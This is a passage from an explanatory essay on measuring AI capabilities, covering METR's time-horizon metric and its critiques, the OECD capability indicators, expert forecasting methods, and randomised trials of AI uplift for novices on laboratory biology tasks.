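The system's 50% time horizon is 64 minutes, and its 80% horizon, which METR also publishes, is about 13 minutes. METR found a similar ratio of about five between the two horizons in 2025. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects them to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have similar trends to each other.

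The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. A system also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

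In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of system-task pairs, every attempt had the same result, although a standard version of the curve predicts about 60%. Some tasks that take humans an hour are therefore much harder for AI than others.

### Why measure in human time?

People who have never heard of a benchmark understand what an hour of work is. Time also has a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that a horizon has doubled, which is not true of an ECI score. METR can retire tasks that every model solves and add longer ones while still reporting results in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian see the opposite trade-off in the ECI, which can include many benchmarks but has points that are harder to interpret.

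Doubling an AI's time horizon doesn't necessarily double its ability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

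### How the suite has grown

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). The 170 tasks came from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of new, shorter tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

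Version 1.1 followed in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53.

| | March 2025 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Much of the apparent speed-up since 2023 came from the change of tasks. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time measured over the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

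The new suite almost immediately had too few hard tasks to measure the best models well. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March Cotra thought that was far too low and guessed over 100 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

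The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks of up to 200 hours. It estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, with a range from about fivefold to about fiftyfold. The interval includes both doubling times from version 1.1, 89 and 131 days, so the update is not evidence of a new acceleration. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week.

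Models did less well on costlier tasks, and their judgement was poorer than experts' where feedback is slow or unclear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

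These results affect how the main trend should be interpreted. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be checked automatically, and those tasks are also the easiest to put into a suite. A suite built from them will tend to contain the work that developers are best at training models to do.

Kinniment and colleagues also fit a capability model, MCI, alongside the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian had already shown that ability can be estimated from the older data without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than their own improved horizon estimates were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how able AI systems are at software tasks, even where its time estimates are wrong.

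### Uncertain human times

Many of the human times are estimated rather than measured. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths in version 1.1 came from an expert's estimate, usually because too few people had finished the task. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In the November suite, most of the human times are estimates.

If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time wouldn't change. It would be more serious if experts overestimated long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, because recent models would then look too good and progress would look too fast.

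ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with these uncertainties included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

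METR accepts that its numbers are rough. It thinks most of its human times are too long because the people it hires have never seen the project before, while most professionals know their own code. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

### What counts as a long task?

METR counts only coherent tasks that are hard to split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task. Debugging a complicated program for several hours counts as one long task, because each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

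Cotra doubts that this distinction holds at the lengths METR is now trying to measure. Teams usually divide a month-long software project into parts, which they can't do with the debugging of one failing test. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months. A colleague has suggested measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need.

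### Clean tasks and real work

Many critics also object that the tasks are unrealistic, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* does. METR largely agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and it has found that AI agents do worse on messier ones. Agents also do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-Bench Verified.

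*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the models could do real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

That comparison probably overstates METR's error. The longer horizons are extrapolations from the models' ECI scores, not METR measurements, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. Employees also bring AI a different mix of problems than a test designer would. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original suite. Someone planning around an eight-hour horizon should not expect to hand a model eight hours of ordinary work.

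### Time horizons outside software

METR's suite covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025 Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR estimated time horizons for other kinds of task, including driver assistance in Tesla cars and simulated robot manipulation. Horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though growing at a similar rate. Tesla's system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

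METR concluded that horizons in other domains also grow exponentially but from very different levels. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A single horizon for AI as a whole would therefore depend mostly on which domains were included.

In some domains, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Kwa and Cheng found only a weak link between human time and AI success in questions about videos. Mertens and colleagues later found the same for a broad range of paid work. A time horizon is hard to interpret in these domains because the AI may fail a five-minute task and succeed on an hour-long one.

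*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents use ordinary computer programs, shows a partial link between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for AI. Two annotators recorded how long each task would take a skilled user. Of the tasks that would take more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the agents. That share fell to 57.4% for tasks between 30 minutes and two hours, and to 44.4% for shorter ones. Many short tasks were still hard because the agents have difficulty finding and clicking the right thing on a screen. Longer tasks took the agents more steps, so human time predicted the number of steps better than it predicted success.

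Timing people is also slow and expensive, and each new benchmark needs its own study. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to avoid this by estimating task difficulty from AI models' results, calibrating it against known human times, and then predicting human times for new tasks. The method works only if human time and AI difficulty have the same relationship in the new benchmark as in the old one. If it were applied to robots, it might wrongly predict that people need hours to pick up a cup, because that task is hard for robots.

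### Racing drones, robots, games and plasmas

Human time is hard to use as a measure for games, though they look like the easiest of the four domains for it. People who finished an ARC-AGI-3 game took about eight minutes, yet Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour software horizon, scored almost nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra's later perfect score with its provider's set-up shows only that its horizon on such puzzles is longer than people take to solve them. Human time doesn't suit Atari games at all, because most have no finish and a good player keeps scoring.

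Human times also exist for household robot tasks, but they can overstate how long the tasks take people. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR competition, the human demonstrations averaged about six minutes and the winner succeeded about half the time. This doesn't establish a six-minute time horizon, because the demonstrators were steering robots by remote control, which is slower than using their own hands.

Length is probably not what makes these tasks hard, either. A person can fold a shirt in seconds, but that may be harder for a robot than carrying boxes across a warehouse for an hour. Nguyen and Fithian see robotics as a good candidate for a scale tied to something the public understands, but warn that human time may not be the right scale.

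A drone race takes both the human and the machine seconds, and the faster one wins. We can still force the results into a time horizon by asking how long a drone could keep racing before it had an even chance of crashing. If every race carried the same independent risk of a crash, M23, the Delft team's most reliable network, would have an even chance of finishing between five and six races in a row, based on its completion rate. The faster M17 would have an even chance of finishing two.

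At the pace of the fastest human in the knockout, 19.14 seconds a race, those figures give M23 a time horizon of just under two minutes and M17 one of about 40 seconds. M23 would look almost three times as capable, even though it is the slower drone. The calculation would also break METR's own rule, because six races in a row are a short task done six times.

The only human time to measure in plasma control is the hours engineers spend designing a controller. An AI agent that could do this design work would have a time horizon, but that would measure the agent's engineering ability. The network that held a plasma in DIII-D for three seconds would still have no time horizon, however well it controlled the plasma.

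## Expert judgement: the OECD capability indicators and forecasting panels

Experts can judge AI systems without a shared test. A neural network that keeps a fusion plasma stable has no time horizon and no place on a capabilities index, but a fusion engineer can still judge how good it is. A roboticist and a linguist can each rate the AI systems in their own field, and someone else can put the ratings side by side. It is harder to know whether the two ratings mean the same thing, or whether they are right.

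The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, are the broadest attempt to measure AI capabilities through expert judgement. Other groups ask panels of experts to forecast AI progress, and those forecasts can later be checked against what happened.

### Nine scales of five levels

The OECD's project took five years. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them. Level 1 on each scale covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The ratings describe AI as of November 2024. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* lists the systems behind the ratings, which differ greatly.

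| Ability | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models; Sony's AIBO robot dog |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning programs |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
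| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation |

(*Metacognition* is the ability to judge one's own thinking, such as knowing when one doesn't know.)

Language models alone would have a weaker profile. They rate only 2 on creativity, and the OECD's *From PISA to AI* rates them 1 on problem solving because they were brittle and made things up.

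The OECD includes manipulation and robotic intelligence because it started from the abilities that people use at work, and many jobs need hands and movement. The Epoch Capabilities Index started from tests for language models, which need no body. The choice of abilities is still a judgement. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) lists a tenth scale, for consciousness, that is not in the main report.

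The OECD gives no overall rating. It suggests that level 5 on every scale could mark human-level general intelligence, so a high level in language would not make up for a low one in manipulation. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is a plain average, so a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another.

### How a level is assigned

To reach a level, an AI system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of the ability described at that level. The experts gave language models a 3 on the language scale because they met most of that level's requirements, although they reasoned poorly and invented facts. The OECD's chapter on method is stricter, and describes a rated system as able to simulate "all aspects" of the ability up to its level. By that standard, language models would probably have received a 2.

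The evidence also varies from scale to scale. The vision scale draws on a sample of 120 applications from a database of more than 600. It also uses ratings of 32 component skills, based on published research, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. For manipulation, a single author, Elena Messina, found 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels and none that covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. The robotic intelligence scale is based on published research, workshops and interviews. The OECD acknowledges that it uses expert judgement where tests don't exist.

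All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which makes AI look about equally capable across domains. The OECD explains that this is partly because the scales run from past achievements at the bottom to unsolved problems at the top. Present-day AI was therefore bound to land near the middle. A 3 for vision and a 2 for manipulation does not mean that AI sees better than it handles objects, because different people set the levels on each scale. The levels are inconsistent across scales even for a single flaw. Language models' tendency to invent facts disappears at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge, which would help prevent it, appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale.

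### Robots on the scales

The OECD attaches typical tasks to every level.

| Level | Manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving cereal boxes from fixed positions into cases | Robot vacuum cleaners, sorting systems |
| 2 | Putting toy blocks into a container | Fruit picking, moving supplies round a hospital |
| 3 | Setting a table, handling delicate materials | Hospital robots that both transport and clean |
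| 4 | Unloading a dishwasher | Cooking with whatever ingredients are available |
| 5 | Helping a person dress, search and rescue | Assisting disabled people at home |

At level 2 of the manipulation scale, robots handle "low to moderate clutter" and some pliable materials, but "elastic or slippery materials remain challenging". At level 2 of the robotic intelligence scale, they carry out "predefined tasks in semi-structured environments with some variability" and have little contact with people.

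These descriptions account for the complexity of a robot's task and surroundings, which speed records don't measure. The Delft racing drone flew a course whose gate positions it already knew, with one task and no instructions to interpret, so it would rate 1 or 2 for robotic intelligence, about the same as a fruit-picking robot. Finding and putting out a wildfire, as the XPRIZE finals required, looks more like level 3 or 4. This difference is more useful than the drone's top speed for deciding whether drones are ready for firefighting.

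The same descriptions don't capture improvement in racing drones, because a drone that doubles its speed on a known course stays at the same level. Plasma control doesn't appear because no human ability corresponds to it. Games appear only in examples, such as winning a video game with an unexpected strategy, which illustrates level 3 of the creativity scale.

It is also hard to tell when a rating should change. The best system in the 2026 BEHAVIOR competition completed 48% of its household tasks, many of them harder than putting blocks in a box. There is a case for raising manipulation from level 2 to level 3, though only in simulation, if "consistently and reliably" means half the time, but not if it means nine times out of ten. The OECD gives no percentage, so two careful raters could disagree without either making a mistake.

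The OECD promised updated scales for early 2026, but its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, announces a new measure of occupations and no revised ratings. The published ratings are therefore two years old and predate the robot model π0.5, all the ARC-AGI-3 scores and the Delft drone's victory in Abu Dhabi.

### From levels to occupations

The new measure turns the nine ratings into one number for each occupation, based on the gap between what the job requires and what AI can do. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* set out the plan in 2025. Experts would judge which level of each ability a job requires, and analysts would extend those judgements to the roughly 900 occupations in O*NET, a database of American jobs.

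OECD (2026) calls the result the AI Capability Gap index. A low figure means that AI is close to what the job requires. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports figures for the major groups of occupations:

| Occupations | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
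| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

The levels on each scale are only ordinal, but an index that adds up gaps treats every step as the same size, both within a scale and between scales. Suppose AI is at level 2 in every ability. Job A needs level 5 in one ability and no more than level 2 in the rest, while job B needs level 3 in four abilities. The total gap is 3 levels for A and 4 for B, so A looks more exposed to AI. But the top levels may be much harder to reach than the lower ones. If we renumber the levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, which keeps their order, the gap is 7 for A and 4 for B, so B looks more exposed.

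Some of the index's findings don't depend on this assumption. If AI already meets a job's requirements on every scale, the gap is zero however we number the levels. Data entry keyers and billing clerks are at or near zero, so the OECD's finding about clerical work is fairly safe, provided the ratings are right. The finding that production workers are more exposed than lawyers is less safe, because it depends on whether a missing level in manipulation is as easy to gain as one in, say, social interaction. Robots might need a decade to gain a level and language models a year, or the reverse.

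The OECD stresses that the index measures potential exposure over the next five to ten years and is not a forecast of job losses. It also finds that some occupations are exposed to language systems and others to robots. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* adds that cost, regulation and social choices will affect what happens. A ministry planning to retrain workers would do better to look at an occupation's nine separate gaps than at the total.

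### Delphi rounds

The *Delphi* method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, tries to keep the benefits of discussion among experts while removing the pressure to agree with a famous or loud colleague. The experts first answer a question separately. An organiser then shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and the experts answer again. This usually continues for two or three rounds.

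For example, five roboticists might estimate that robots will reliably unload dishwashers in unfamiliar homes by 2028, 2029, 2031, 2034 and 2045, with a median of 2031. The person who said 2045 explains that touch sensors in grippers wear out within weeks, which the others had not considered. After hearing this, the group might answer 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036 and 2042 in the next round, with a median of 2034.

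But experts can agree and still be wrong. They may move towards the middle because they are tired, or because being the odd one out is uncomfortable even anonymously. If all five have overlooked the same thing, more rounds won't reveal it.

### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another approach at Delft around 1990. It first tests the experts on questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows and they don't, then gives more weight to those who did well.

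Experts answer each test question with a low, a middle and a high estimate, chosen so that the truth should fall between the low and high ones 90% of the time. The organiser then scores each expert on *calibration* and *information*. Calibration is the chance that an expert whose stated percentages were exactly right would fit the answers at least as badly as this one did. Information is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration is below a cut-off, often 0.05, get no weight.

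In this invented example, three experts answer ten test questions and then estimate the chance that a robot will pass a certain test within three years.

| Expert | Truth inside the range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 80% | 30% |
| B | 5 of 10 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0% | 90% |
| C | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 20% | 45% |

A simple average of the forecasts is 55%. Cooke's weights give 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 45% = 33%. Expert B was the most precise and the most confident, but half the true answers fell outside B's ranges. Expert C's ranges contained every true answer, but only because they were so wide that they gave little information.

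With only ten questions, an expert whose ranges contain the truth 90% of the time would still capture seven or fewer answers about 7% of the time. The test questions also have to resemble the real one. Someone who knows how often last year's robots dropped cups may have no special insight into robots three years from now.

### The record on AI

Forecasts of AI progress now have a short track record. Much of it comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares subject experts with *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics.

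In 2022 the institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 people were rewarded for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated the best scores AI would reach by June 2025 on three language-model benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long reading passages). According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), experts had given the results that AI achieved probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and superforecasters underestimated progress even more. None of these is a bad miss alone. Better language models raise all three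 scores, so the misses are closer to one mistake than to three, and the chance of all three happening together was higher than the roughly 2% it would be if the results were independent.

The institute's biosecurity study, published in July 2025, found a more worrying error. It surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, who thought recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. One milestone that mattered to the estimate was a score on a virology test. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach it until 2030, but AI had reached it in early 2025.

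This error came more from not knowing what AI could already do than from failing to predict the future. Biosecurity experts know what a dangerous pathogen could do, but they don't necessarily follow the latest language models. A few test questions in Cooke's style, such as what the best model currently scores on a related exam, might have exposed the problem. But weighting forecasts by the answers would have given the most weight to people who knew about AI, who may know less about epidemics.

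### The 2026 panel

The institute's main project is now a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which started in June 2025. The same people answer new questions every few months, so the institute can track how their opinions change and score their forecasts as outcomes become known. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and that the first three surveys produced over 460,000 words of written explanations.

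In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the median forecasts.

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

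Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling roughly every seven months, the pace METR first reported in 2025. METR's November estimate is nearly twice as fast, and at that pace the horizon would reach about seven hours by the end of the year. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but the panel's forecasts already look too low.

The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. They expected the horizon to more than double in eight months, then take until about 2030 to grow by another factor of 2.4. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered each question without comparing the two. Cooke's method wouldn't detect this, but a Delphi organiser could show the experts both answers and ask them to explain.

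The panel gives much later dates for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The milestone leaves out physical work, so even an accurate forecast would provide little information about robots.

Bringing all the experts' dates forward to correct for their caution would have helped with language models since 2022, but the size of the error varied from question to question, and the record covers too few years to show whether the bias is permanent. Forecasts about physical machines have instead been too optimistic. In the mid-2010s, several car and technology companies expected driverless cars to be common within about five years, and they weren't.

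### Questions and summaries

A panel's published results also depend on how the organiser words the questions and reports the answers. One question in the institute's panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked members to predict how the panel would later judge which description fitted best. The institute first reported the answers as the members' own probabilities for each scenario. But someone who is 90% sure that progress will be moderate, and who expects a third of the panel to call it rapid, would answer "one third" for rapid progress while thinking it unlikely. The institute corrected its report after readers complained, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

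In February 2026 the institute published a summary of when superforecasters expected AI to beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment, the company that recruits many of those superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for their views and that the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the matter.

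Medians also hide disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for a set of hard programming problems, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of them by 2030. The institute wants to identify the panel members who have been most accurate on such questions and then look at their views on other questions. This is close to Cooke's idea but does not use his formula.

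Experts can agree on a measurement and still disagree about what follows from it. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters to suppose that AI had reached certain results on tests of AI research, then to predict how much progress would accelerate. METR ran this pilot because people who accept the same test results differ widely over whether automated research would transform the economy or have fairly little effect.

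### Fields with few experts

In a large panel, individual errors partly cancel. Plasma control has far fewer experts to draw on. The people best able to judge a new controller for DIII-D are mostly those who build controllers for DIII-D, and they have a stake in the answer. Drone racing has a similar problem. If a field had eight qualified people and five of them worked in two laboratories, those five would provide little more than two independent opinions.

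There are also fewer results to test the experts on. Forecasters of language models can be scored on dozens of benchmarks a year, while a paper on a plasma controller may report only two real discharges. An organiser could still ask questions that resolve within months, such as how many of the next 50 discharges on EXL-50U will disrupt, or whether an autonomous drone will beat Minchan Kim at the next championship. The answers would help show which experts to trust on longer-term questions.

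Where tests are scarce, expert judgement is often the only evidence available, and experts' descriptions can be more useful than a score. The OECD's experts rated manipulation at level 2 but added that robots will still affect jobs wherever a factory can standardise its objects and surroundings, which a success rate would not show. People who work with the machines also know about worn sensors, bad lighting and operators who step in to help, none of which appears on a leaderboard.

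However, experts can judge only what they know about. The OECD rates abilities that researchers have demonstrated in published work. To spot changes sooner, it plans a monthly expert survey and a separate study of possible breakthroughs. The Delft drone won its race in April 2025, and the paper explaining how it works came out in 2026. That delay matters little when the result is public, as the race was. But a company or army that builds a more capable drone in private may never publish, and an outside panel would go on rating the drones it had seen.

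## Detecting dangerous capability in the physical world

Measuring danger requires combining scores differently than measuring general progress does. A project that causes serious harm usually has several steps and fails if any of them fails. Suppose someone using an AI system has a 90% chance of completing each of the first two steps and a 10% chance of completing the third. The average is 63%, but the chance of completing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%.

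| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 90% | 10% | 63% | 8% |
| Easy steps become certain | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Hard step improves | 90% | 90% | 50% | 77% | 41% |

Perfecting the two easy steps barely raises the chance of success, while improving the hard step makes success five times as likely. The chance of completing a project cannot exceed the chance of completing its least likely step. The geometric mean ranks projects with the same number of steps in the same order as their overall chance of success. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, which is a nuisance when comparing whole fields but correct here, because a project with an impossible step cannot succeed.

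When there are several routes to the same harm, an average understates the danger if one route is far easier than the others. Suppose three routes have a 1%, a 2% and a 41% chance of success. The average is about 15%, but anyone free to choose would take the third route. If three people each tried a different route, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 43%. Averaging across the steps of a single route overstates the danger when one step is very hard.

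### When steps depend on each other

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, which is often wrong. Someone who works carefully at one step will probably work carefully at the next. Without that assumption, the 8% chance of completing all three steps at the starting point becomes a range of 0 to 10%, and the 41% chance after the hard step improves becomes a range of 30% to 50%. These ranges don't overlap, so improving the weakest step still matters most in this example.

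A low success rate can still be dangerous if a person can try repeatedly. Someone with a 10% chance at each try has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven tries, if the tries are independent and failing only wastes time. People can also get round a hard step by paying an expert or choosing another method, so a tester who measures that step accurately may still misjudge the danger.

### Virology on paper

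In biology, the hard step could be knowing what to do or physically doing it, and most tests measure knowledge. The *Virology Capabilities Test*, written by virologists, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out a harmful project from start to finish. Even the knowledge scores need careful interpretation, since the Beam model's developers used only 107 of the 279 questions, leaving out the 172 that need images.

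In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a high score doesn't measure how much the model would help a person.

Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people perform with AI than without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured uplift on written and computer-based tasks. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. On long written answers about virology, novices did about as well without AI (0.582) as with it (0.534).

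### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested uplift in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet without AI, and the other 77 used the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off.

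Over eight weeks, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its result is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

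The team then pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but it could have slightly reduced the chance of success.

Intermediate progress was a more sensitive measure. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. If AI is starting to help novices, tracking intermediate steps should show it earlier than counting completed projects.

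The AI group's results also show that a good score on one task can be a poor guide to overall performance. In that group, 69% completed the cell-growing task, but only about 16% completed the DNA-assembly task and 5% completed all three core tasks.

The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. The researchers supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. Other features may have made AI look less useful. The participants were novices, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

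### Bad hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers an explanation for the novices' failure other than a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing. If tacit knowledge were the obstacle, better language models might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reread the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks with researchers from the think tank RAND.

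A reanalysis of the study by Hong and colleagues focused on the DNA-assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any hands-on work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that many of them had requested both right and wrong items, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, rather than 21%.

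The difference matters because AI models give better advice than they used to. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. If newer models enabled 90% of the group to make a workable plan, and 41% of those people then succeeded, about 37% of the group would complete the task, up from 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who made good plans in 2025 may also have been better with their hands.

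SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that relying on inexperience in general is a weak security strategy, because the simplest path to misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. Their argument concerns the easiest route, whereas the trial tested one particular route.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable randomised trial since. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes stronger effects in the institute's own tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. The fivefold figure is for plans, which are also where the novices in the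 2025 trial went wrong.

Trials like this are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* proposes running a trial every six months to check whether the quicker written tests still predict trial results. It also recommends pilot studies of how much AI helps experts, a group the 2025 trial left out.

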